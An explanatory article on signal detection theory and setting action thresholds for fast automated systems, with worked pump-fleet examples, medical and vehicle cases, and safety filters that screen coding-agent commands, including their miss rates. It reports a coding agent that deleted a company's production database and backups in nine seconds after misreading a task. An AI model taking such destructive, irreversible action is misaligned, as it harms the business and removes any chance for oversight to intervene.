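# Setting action thresholds for AI systems that act fast on uncertain inputs

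## What a threshold does in a fast automated system

An action threshold is the level of evidence at which an automated system takes a given action, such as braking a car, shutting off a machine or blocking a computer command. The system first reduces its inputs to a score, which rises as the inputs point more strongly to the event the system is meant to detect. The score can take any value in a range, but the system either acts or doesn't, so someone has to set the threshold, the score at which it acts.

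The study of such thresholds is called signal detection theory. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to the psychologist Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation such as the heaviness of a weight varies from trial to trial because of random noise in the nervous system. The lighter of two weights will therefore sometimes feel heavier. On this view, a person who picks the wrong weight does so because the measurement was wrong, not because they guessed. A pressure gauge or a camera can give a wrong measurement in the same way. Engineers developed the modern theory for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists and doctors then adopted it.

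*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the basic difficulty of setting a threshold with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will misdiagnose some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones. Moving the threshold only changes the mix of errors. At 20, the doctor misses fewer diseased eyes but alarms more healthy people, and at 35 the reverse happens.

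Lowering a threshold to catch more true cases can cause many more false alarms. In a hypothetical breast screening example from Swets, Dawes and Monahan, radiologists who follow up every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 5% find 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 of every 100 cancers but falsely alarm 50 of every 100 women without cancer. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how common cancer is and how much harm each kind of error does, and neither can be determined from the scores alone.

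Systems that act on thresholds work at very different speeds. An implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a deadly rhythm, has a few seconds. In *Clinical Comparison of ICD Detection Algorithms that Include Rapid-VT Zones*, which covered 62 patients, devices from three makers began charging on average 3.0 to 4.2 seconds after doctors deliberately set off such a rhythm. A driverless car may have to brake before anyone outside it could look at the scene. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a child, by Waymo's account in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs its own computer commands, can have each command checked automatically in a fraction of a second. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno,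 2026) reports a median of 120 milliseconds for one checking model.

### Four outcomes and four rates

A system either acts or holds back, and the event is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | System acts | System does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Event present** | Hit | Miss |
| **Event absent** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The false alarm in this table can also do serious harm. *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* (Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues, 2021) describes a 19-year-old whose defibrillator mistook electrical noise for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and usually fatal rhythm. The device gave two needless shocks, which caused real fibrillation.

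Counting the outcomes over many cases gives the rates on which everything else depends:

- The **hit rate** is the share of real events that the system flags: hits ÷ (hits + misses). Doctors know it as sensitivity and computer scientists as recall.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless cases that the system flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections). Another name for it is the false positive rate.
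- The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which the event is really present: (hits + misses) ÷ all cases.
- The **predictive value** is the share of alarms that are true: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).

People often confuse the hit rate with the predictive value. A memory test that Wixted uses as an example shows the difference. A person sees 25 faces they have studied mixed with 25 new ones, and calls each face "old" or "new". Participant A correctly calls 84% of the old faces old and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. Participant B says "old" much more readily, with a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 50%, but B's "old" answers are less likely to be correct. With equal numbers of old and new faces, B produces 98 hits for every 50 false alarms, so about 66% of B's "old" answers are correct, which is B's predictive value. A's is 84%.

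A and B have equally good memories, even though A averages 84% correct answers and B only 74%. That average combines how well a person can tell old faces from new with how much evidence the person wants before saying "old". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the memory signals of old faces and of new faces each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and it measures the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. This distance, called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is about 2 for both participants. The difference between them is that B has set a lower threshold.

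Moving the threshold does not change d′, so designers who want fewer misses and fewer false alarms together need better evidence or a better way of reading it. In Beno's experiment, language models checked 2,643 synthetic agent actions against 28 safety rules, first with the plain rules and then with examples and counterexamples marking where each rule stops. For one model, Jev 1.14, the hit rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of 252 harmless actions that it needlessly interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Moving a threshold along an unchanged score could not have improved both figures. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, which is only a rough assumption here, d′ would have risen from about 1.7 to about 3.8.

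More often, designers have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by the AI company Anthropic, reports error rates for a two-stage filter on the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The fast first stage, which is instructed to lean toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reasons step by step, then re-examines the flagged actions. Together the two stages block only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage was bound to risk more misses, because it can release flagged actions but can't catch any that the first stage let through. The 17% figure is rough, since it represents about nine misses out of 52, but the direction of the tradeoff is clear.

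### The choices open to the system

So far the system has had two choices, but real systems usually have more. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision maker with several graded actions can set two or three thresholds on the same scale. A radiologist, for instance, might order a biopsy, take further images or ask the patient to come back early. A fast automated system has four options. It can act, do nothing, gather more evidence, or escalate, which means passing the case to a person for a decision.

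Anthropic's filter has all of them. It lets most actions run, blocks some, and takes a second look at those that the first stage flags. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running in a mode with no user to ask, the software ends the process instead. This is the default action, which takes effect if neither the system nor a person decides in time. Every scheme that relies on a person needs one, though it is easy to overlook.

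Doing nothing belongs among a system's possible actions because the situation keeps changing while the system waits. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never predicted her path correctly.

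Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. They therefore designed the software to hold back the brakes for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard again or the human operator took over. It gave the operator no alert when the pause began. In Tempe, the software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a one-second pause would take up most of the remaining time. The design also did not allow hard braking merely to soften a collision that the car could no longer avoid. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or lessen it, but this one had been looking down until about a second before impact.

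These design choices amounted to a decision to keep driving, even though they look like restraint on paper. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A designer who raises a threshold to avoid false alarms is choosing the default action for every case below it, and has to consider what that action does when the event is real.

A system can have a threshold even if nobody has set one. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that whenever an AI agent runs a command or commits a change, it is also choosing not to ask for guidance. The researchers gave eight language models a series of predictions, told them how accurate a prediction of that kind tends to be, and let them either go ahead or hand the case to a person. From the answers, they worked out the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.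 A company that swapped one of these models for the other would change its threshold drastically, quite possibly without noticing.

### What speed changes

Slower decisions involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, as when a radiologist reads a scan. But a radiologist's doubtful case can usually wait for a colleague, and the patient can refuse a biopsy. Speed removes these safeguards, because the action may be over before anyone can review it.

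In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, and all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, quoted in Information Age. Even if that figure is somewhat off, a person who noticed the command as it started would barely have had time to read it. Human review could have helped only before the command ran, but requiring approval for every command slows the agent to human speed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes such oversight as the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run in parallel.

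How much a wrong action matters depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. When Anthropic's filter blocks a harmless command, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another route, so the mistake adds one retry. The filter can just as quickly let through a command that wipes a database, and that damage may be permanent.

A fast automated system also repeats its mistakes. Human reviewers vary in the mistakes they make, but a threshold in software produces the same kind of mistake wherever the software runs, until someone changes the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company made its filter the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. One classifier therefore now checks the commands of a very large number of users. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block 40 of every 10,000 harmless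 commands, compared with 850 at the 8.5% rate of its first stage alone. Neither rate would trouble one person running a few dozen commands in an afternoon, but across all users the difference adds up to a great deal of interrupted work. Misses multiply in the same way, and they are harder to see because nobody gets a message about them.

### A fleet of pumps

In an invented example, a system monitors a fleet of industrial pumps and can shut any of them down. It judges 10,000 cases a day, each a single check of one pump, and 10 of those cases are real faults.

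| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cases per day | 10,000 |
| Real faults per day | 10 (base rate 0.1%) |
| Scores of harmless cases | Normal curve, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Scores of faults | Normal curve, mean 3, standard deviation 1 |
| Separation | d′ = 3 |
| Cost of a missed fault | 50 units |
| Cost of a false shutdown | 1 unit |
| Cost of an operator's check | 0.1 unit |
| Cost of a correct decision | 0 |
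| Time before a fault does its damage | 10 minutes |

With a d′ of 3, this is a fairly good detector, better than the memories in Wixted's example, but the scores for harmless cases and faults still overlap. About 95% of values on a normal curve lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so most harmless cases score between −2 and 2 and most faults between 1 and 5. A score of 1.5 could come from either. Because there are 999 harmless cases for every fault, healthy pumps will produce unusually high scores quite regularly.

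However, one missed fault does as much harm as 50 false shutdowns, which favors shutting pumps down on fairly thin evidence. A formula that weighs these harms against the base rate gives the exact threshold. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, show why counting correct decisions is no substitute for this formula. In one of their simulations, a false alarm lost 15 points and a miss lost only 1. The threshold with the most correct answers, 84%, earned an average of 7.1 points per decision, while a stricter one that got 82% right earned 7.5.

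As before, the system can shut the pump down, leave it running, wait for another reading or call an operator. The operator's check counts as a tenth of the loss from a false shutdown, assuming for simplicity that the operator answers correctly and in time. Waiting and calling both use up some of the ten minutes. If time runs out before the operator answers, the pump keeps running by default, and a real fault then counts as a miss, with the full loss of 50 units.

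## Placing one threshold: evidence, base rate and costs

In the pump example, the bell curves for harmless cases and for faults are centered on 0 and 3 and cross at 1.5. A score of 1.5 is as probable from a fault as from a harmless case, so it isn't evidence for either. At 2.5 the fault curve is about 20 times as high as the harmless curve, and at 0 it is about a hundredth as high.

This ratio of heights, called the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more probable a score is if the event is present than if it is absent. With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score (for the pumps it doubles with every 0.23 added), so setting a threshold on one is equivalent to setting a threshold on the other. But if signals vary more than noise does, as in a case Landy works through in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, very low scores point to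 the event as well as very high ones, and the best rule needs a threshold at each end. Pumps might behave this way if a blocked inlet lowered the pressure and a blocked outlet raised it. The likelihood ratio would still rank the cases properly, so a designer who doubts that the scores follow these bell curves can set the threshold on the ratio itself.

### The ROC curve

With the threshold at 3, the pump system catches 50% of faults and flags 0.13% of harmless cases. At 2 the figures are 84% and 2.3%, and at 1 they are 98% and 16%. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system never acts, to the top right, where it always acts. A detector that guesses at random gives a straight line between those corners. The better the detector, the closer its curve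 comes to the top left corner, where it would catch every fault with no false alarms.

Discrimination, measured by d′, determines the curve, and each threshold corresponds to one point on it. Suppose cheaper sensors reduced the pumps' d′ from 3 to 2 while the threshold stayed at 2.5. The system would still shut down 62 healthy pumps a day, because their scores would not change, but it would catch only 3.1 of the 10 daily faults instead of 6.9.

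Assuming a d′ of 3 is already generous. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) lists published values of about 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. It reports that common diagnostic tests typically fall between 1 and 2 and rarely reach 3.

Researchers often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Landy shows that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. For the pumps, the area is 0.98. But the area summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a high value is no evidence that the chosen threshold is a good one.

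The slope of the curve is more helpful for that. Swets and colleagues explain that the slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold. The curve is steep near the bottom left, where lowering the threshold a little adds many hits and few false alarms. It flattens further along, and each extra hit comes with more false alarms. The best threshold is the point where another hit is no longer worth the added false alarms, which depends on how common the event is and how serious each kind of error is.

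### The rule for the best threshold

Take a single pump, and call the probability that it has a fault q. If the system shuts it down, the expected cost is the chance that the pump was healthy times the cost of a false alarm, (1 − q) × C_FA. If the system leaves it running, the expected cost is q × C_miss. Shutting down is cheaper when

q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

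If a false shutdown costs 1 unit and a missed fault costs 50, the threshold is a fault probability of 1/51, or about 0.02. The system should therefore shut down a pump that is almost 98% likely to be healthy. Of 51 pumps exactly at the threshold, one has a fault on average. Leaving them all running costs 50 units for the missed fault, and shutting them all down costs the same for 50 false shutdowns.

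The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because the probability q already includes it. A raw score does not include it, so a threshold on the score needs one more step. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after seeing a score equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. If p is the base rate, the odds beforehand are p/(1 − p), and the system should act when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (C_FA / C_miss).

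Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the general form of this rule in 1954. For the pumps, the required ratio is 999 × 1/50, or about 20, so a shutdown is worthwhile only when the score is at least about 20 times as probable from a fault as from a harmless case. If the scores for faults and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, the matching score is d′/2 + ln(required ratio)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the pumps, this is 1.5 + 3.0/3, or 2.50.

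The base rate and the costs move the threshold in opposite directions. If both errors cost the same, the rarity of faults would raise the threshold from 1.5 to 3.80. The high cost of a miss lowers it by 1.30. Landy describes airport baggage screeners and radiologists as being in the same position because they look for rare things that are disastrous to miss.

The table compares the best threshold with three other policies over one day.

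| Policy | Score threshold | Hits | Misses | False shutdowns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shut down | none | 0 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Act above probability 0.5 | 3.80 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 395 |
| Act above probability 0.02 | 2.50 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 62 | 216 |
| Act where the curves cross | 1.50 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 667 | 701 |

A threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest mistakes, under nine a day compared with 65 at the best threshold. But it costs nearly twice as much, because almost all of its mistakes are missed faults. Setting the threshold where the curves cross costs more than switching the system off. Even at the best threshold, nine out of ten shutdowns are needless because faults are rare.

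The pump example assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. When they do have a cost, the threshold should depend on how much worse a miss is than a hit, and how much worse a false alarm is than a correct all-clear. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with published estimates for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, so a miss added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, so a false alarm added $105. A miss was therefore about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the 37 times obtained by dividing $6,159 by $168. Missing even a terrible disease may add very little harm if there is no effective treatment for it.

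### How far the threshold moves

With everything else held constant, the best threshold for the pumps changes with the cost ratio as follows.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false shutdown | Act above probability | Score threshold | Hits per day | False shutdowns per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 3.03 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.50 | 6.9 | 62 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 2.04 | 8.3 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.50 | 9.3 | 668 |

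The threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so doubling the ratio lowers the score threshold by only 0.23. A rough estimate of the ratio is therefore often good enough. If the true ratio is 50, the daily cost rises from 216 to 228 if the designer assumes 25, and to 233 if the designer assumes 100. A tenfold error is more serious, raising the daily cost to 308 if the designer assumes 5 and to 468 if the designer assumes 500.

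Base rates can vary greatly from place to place. Kaivanto and Steel apply one tuberculosis test, with an assumed d′ of 1, to three populations, and treat a miss as 400 times as bad as a false alarm in all of them. At the US rate of 50 cases per 100,000 people, the best threshold requires a likelihood ratio of 5. It catches only about 14% of cases, with a false alarm rate under 2%. In Lusaka province in Zambia, with 870 cases per 100,000, the best threshold requires a ratio of only 0.28. It catches 96% of cases but gives false alarms for 78% of healthy people. Romania falls in between. Using the US cost ratio everywhere is a simplification, but it isolates the effect of the base rate.

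### Thresholds that nobody chose

Many organizations have never done this calculation. Swets (1992) argued in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that people in many important practical fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation, and gave HIV blood tests as one example.

Each manufacturer set the threshold for its own test, and Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for the choices. One widely used test caught 95% of infections and falsely flagged 17% of uninfected samples. Another, about equally good at distinguishing infected from uninfected samples, caught 92% and falsely flagged 5%. The manufacturers had chosen these thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and did not change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. They also kept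 the same thresholds for groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If each kind of error did the same harm in every group, the required likelihood ratio would fall from about 3,000 to about 1 over that range.

Leaving the threshold to each person's judgment can be just as arbitrary. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Among the 121 technicians who used ultrasound, false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, and Swets and colleagues found no sign that the field had responded. Commercial weather forecasters, however, had been using the cost formula for more than 25 years by 2000, so the calculation is practical where people want to use it.

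The usual default in machine learning is to act above a probability of 0.5, which is right only if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss. Judging a system by its accuracy, the share of its decisions that are correct, also treats the two errors as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure and appeared in more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers.

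Some developers replace 0.5 with a threshold that scores well on another general-purpose measure. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tried 99 thresholds and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. That average does not depend on the base rate. Using it for the pumps would lead to 1.5, the threshold that is worse than having no system. The paper does note that the right threshold in practice may depend on the costs of the two errors.

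*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for language models that turn harmful during further training. The developers set its threshold mainly with a formula that gives predictive value twice the weight of the hit rate. This favors avoiding false alarms over avoiding misses, which is odd for a safety alarm unless false alarms have very serious consequences. The formula doesn't include the consequences of either error, so it can't show whether that preference is justified.

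*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on sorting computer security alerts, replaces the 0.5 threshold with C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss), where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. The formula works only if a stated probability of 2% means a fault in 2% of such cases. If the probabilities are off, a designer can instead choose the threshold that would have had the lowest total cost on past cases. Flores and colleagues note that this has the same effect as correcting the probabilities first.

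### Capping the false alarm rate

A designer who would rather not state costs can limit one error rate instead. The usual method, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, caps the false alarm rate and then catches as many events as the cap allows. If the plant caps false shutdowns at ten a day, the threshold is 3.09. The system then catches 4.6 faults, and the total cost is 278 instead of 216.

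A cap makes sense if the plant's staff can restart only ten pumps a day. An eleventh false shutdown would do far more harm than any of the first ten, but the cost formula counts them all equally. A cap also suits a system whose base rate is unknown or keeps changing, because setting it requires only the scores of harmless cases, which are plentiful. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) keeps this advantage and limits both kinds of error by letting the system leave some cases undecided.

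A cap on one error rate can hide a very poor rate for the other. Scurich and colleagues calculate that with a d′ of 1, holding one error rate to 10% raises the other to about 60%, and holding it to 1% raises the other to about 90%. A cap borrowed from another field can also be far too loose. Statisticians conventionally accept a false alarm rate of 5%, which for the pumps would mean 500 false shutdowns a day and a total cost of 543, again worse than having no system.

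To keep the false alarm rate within the cap, the threshold should be somewhat stricter than a sample of harmless cases suggests, with a bigger margin for a smaller sample. If exactly the permitted share of the sample lies above the threshold, the true false alarm rate will exceed the cap roughly half the time, because the highest scores in a sample vary by luck. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that the excess can be large.

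### When people cannot agree on the costs

The main objection to the cost formula is that nobody can supply the numbers. If a failing pump could kill a worker, the plant would have to decide how many shutdowns are as bad as a death. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) makes a similar objection to cost-based methods in science. It argues that the costs of wrongly concluding that the planet is warming are intractable and differ from one decision to the next, so researchers would do better to keep false positives low. Even people facing the same decision may value its outcomes differently. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients vary in how they weigh the two.

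The difficulty is real, but declining to name a cost ratio doesn't avoid having one. In the words of Swets and colleagues, "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure". Turning the rule around gives the ratio for which a threshold would be best:

C_miss / C_FA = [(1 − p)/p] ÷ (likelihood ratio at the threshold).

A manager who sets the pump threshold at 3, where the likelihood ratio is 90, treats a missed fault as about 11 times as bad as a false shutdown. The cap of ten false shutdowns a day implies a ratio of about 8.5, and the 5% cap implies about 650. Managers who chose one of these thresholds by intuition can check it by judging whether the implied ratio is reasonable.

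Kaivanto and Steel apply the same reasoning to the 5% convention in science. For a test with a d′ of 2, a 5% false alarm rate is best only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss, equal 3.63. If the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, the convention implies that a false alarm is 3.63 times as bad as a miss. If only one such hypothesis in ten is true, it implies that a miss is about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The same convention therefore implies opposite priorities in different fields. Kaivanto and Steel add that an implied ratio is not evidence of anyone's motives, since people may adopt a threshold out of habit.

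An implied ratio also lets people argue about a threshold without putting a price on a life. Moving the pump threshold from 2.50 to 1.50 would catch 2.4 more faults a day and cause about 606 more false shutdowns, or roughly 250 for each extra fault caught. Workers and managers can debate whether that is worth it. Swets and colleagues see this openness to criticism as an advantage, because nobody can correct a threshold that rests on unexplained intuition. The two groups may still disagree, particularly if the workers bear the consequences of missed faults and the owners pay for the shutdowns. The formula can't be used to settle whose valuation should count, but people can use it to see when the disagreement matters. A dispute over whether the ratio is 25 or 100 matters much less than one over whether it is 5 or 500.

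People who disagree about costs may still be able to agree on which system to use. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way of comparing systems across a whole range of cost ratios. They began from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, which reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer is willing to undergo nine needless biopsies to find one cancer. For each such probability t, the method calculates a net benefit:

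net benefit = [hits − false alarms × t/(1 − t)] ÷ number of cases.

A decision curve plots this figure against t, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. A later paper, also titled *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023), describes a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer in men with high PSA readings. One had a larger area under its ROC curve, 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were less reliable. Unlike a comparison of the models' accuracy, the decision curves showed that neither model was better than giving every man a biopsy unless the patient's threshold was above 30%, and few men would want to be that sure before having a biopsy.

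For the pumps, the net benefit at a cost ratio of 50 is equivalent to catching 5.7 faults a day with no false shutdowns. The equivalent is 3.7 faults at a ratio of 10 and 8.7 at 1,000. The system is therefore worth having at any ratio in that range, provided that the threshold suits the ratio. This is harder to achieve for an automatic system than for a doctor, because a doctor can apply a different threshold to each patient, while the pump software needs a single threshold before it starts. Decision curves can thus show which detector to buy without showing which threshold to set.

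Developers can at least show how much their results depend on the cost ratio they choose. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal order of offers or move it out. It specifies seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to probability thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.10.

### People's own thresholds

When people set a threshold by feel, they usually move it in the right direction but not far enough, a bias psychologists call conservatism. *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020) tested ten people who judged whether faint striped patches tilted left or right. In different sessions, 25%, 50% or 75% of the patches tilted right, and a correct answer for one direction could earn up to twice as many points as for the other. The researchers explained these conditions and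 reminded participants of them every 50 trials, but eight of the ten still shifted their thresholds too little in response to both the base rates and the payoffs. Five of those eight responded significantly less to payoffs than to base rates and one did the opposite, though the average difference across the group was not significant.

This was a small study, and three of its participants were also authors. But Landy describes conservatism as the typical finding, and *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (Ackermann and Landy, 2015) also reports it in a visual detection task. The best-fitting explanation there was that participants used distorted versions of the true probabilities and rewards. Another explanation is that perceptual noise doesn't follow a bell curve, in which case people's thresholds may be closer to optimal than they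 appear.

The tilt experiment used mild imbalances, at most three to one for base rates and two to one for payoffs. With the pumps, harmless cases outnumber faults by 999 to one, and Landy cites evidence that people choose thresholds poorly when the base rate is far from 50%. An operator who started at the neutral threshold of 1.5 and moved only halfway to the best one would set it at 2.0. The system would then catch 8.4 faults a day but shut down 227 healthy pumps, at a cost of 307 instead of the 216 at the best threshold.

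## Why most alarms for rare events are false

With the pump threshold at its best setting of 2.50, an engineer who inspected every pump the system shut down would find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. Bayes' rule shows why. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, true alarms make up p × H of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − p) × F. The predictive value is therefore

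predictive value = p × H ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F].

For the pumps, true alarms make up 0.07% of all cases and false alarms 0.62%, which gives a predictive value of 10%.

When p is small, the false alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate, because true alarms can't make up more than a fraction p of all cases, while false alarms can come from almost all of them. If the pump system caught every fault at its present false alarm rate, its predictive value would rise only to 14%. Halving the false alarm rate without catching any more faults would raise it to 18%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to a ninth of its present level for half of the shutdowns to be justified.

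The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds of a fault before the alarm, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the alarm's likelihood ratio, H/F. For the pumps, H/F is about 111, so an alarm is strong evidence of a fault. But the odds before the alarm were 1 to 999, so the alarm raises them to only about 1 to 9.

Suppose better maintenance cut faults from ten a day to one and the threshold stayed the same. The system would still shut down 62 healthy pumps a day, but it would catch 0.7 faults instead of 6.9, so its predictive value would fall to about 1%. Its hit rate, false alarm rate and ROC curve would not change.

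### Intrusions and collisions

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion left traces in about ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and falsely flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records would have a predictive value of 66%. Catching 70% of intrusions instead would reduce that only to 58%. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, only about 2% of alarms would be true even with perfect detection.

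Axelsson then compared these requirements with published tests of real detectors. Detectors that looked for unusual behavior had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attacks came close to the target, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. The target depends on Axelsson's assumption that a security officer would stop responding if more than about half of the alarms were false. That assumption came from research on industrial plants, since nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

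Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about collision warnings. Even a device with a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate will mostly give false warnings, because drivers rarely come close to crashing. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, cite an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. In early data from a road trial, a warning system sounded about 1.5 times an hour. At that rate, someone who drove for an hour a day would hear nearly 14,000 warnings for each collision. Some of those would be useful, since a near miss also warrants one, but Smith and Zhang still expected needless warnings to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude. They mention an industry guideline of less than one needless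 warning a week, which could still mean up to 1,300 per collision.

Although rarity makes most alarms false, it makes the absence of an alarm more reliable. When the pump system leaves a pump running, the pump is healthy 99.97% of the time. Most of this accuracy comes from faults being rare, because a system that never stopped a pump would be right 99.9% of the time.

### When a low predictive value is worth accepting

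A predictive value of 10% is right for the pumps because each fault caught saves 50 units and each false shutdown costs 1. In a day the system saves 346 units by catching faults and loses 62 through false shutdowns. More generally, a system that acts on its alarms does better than no system when

predictive value > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the same probability threshold as before, about 2% for the pumps. If faults become ten times rarer and the alarm threshold stays at 2.50, the predictive value is 1%, which is below that 2%. The plant would then lose 78 units a day with the system and 50 without it.

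A threshold can pass this test and still be too low, because the test uses the average alarm, and the weakest alarms also need to be worth acting on. If the plant lowered the threshold from 2.50 to 2.04, the predictive value would be 3.8%, still above 2%. But only 1.4 of the roughly 147 extra shutdowns would be for real faults, which is about 1%, and the daily cost would rise from 216 to 292.

The calculation also assumes that the sixtieth false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first, which is often wrong. A repair crew may have time for only 20 inspections a day, and people who hear mostly false alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, so that correct alarms lose their value too. A low predictive value is much harder to justify when the action is dangerous. An alarm that sends a nurse to check on a patient can acceptably be wrong far more often than one that triggers a shock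 from an implanted defibrillator.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have tested this trade-off on a large scale with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the flagged stays, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

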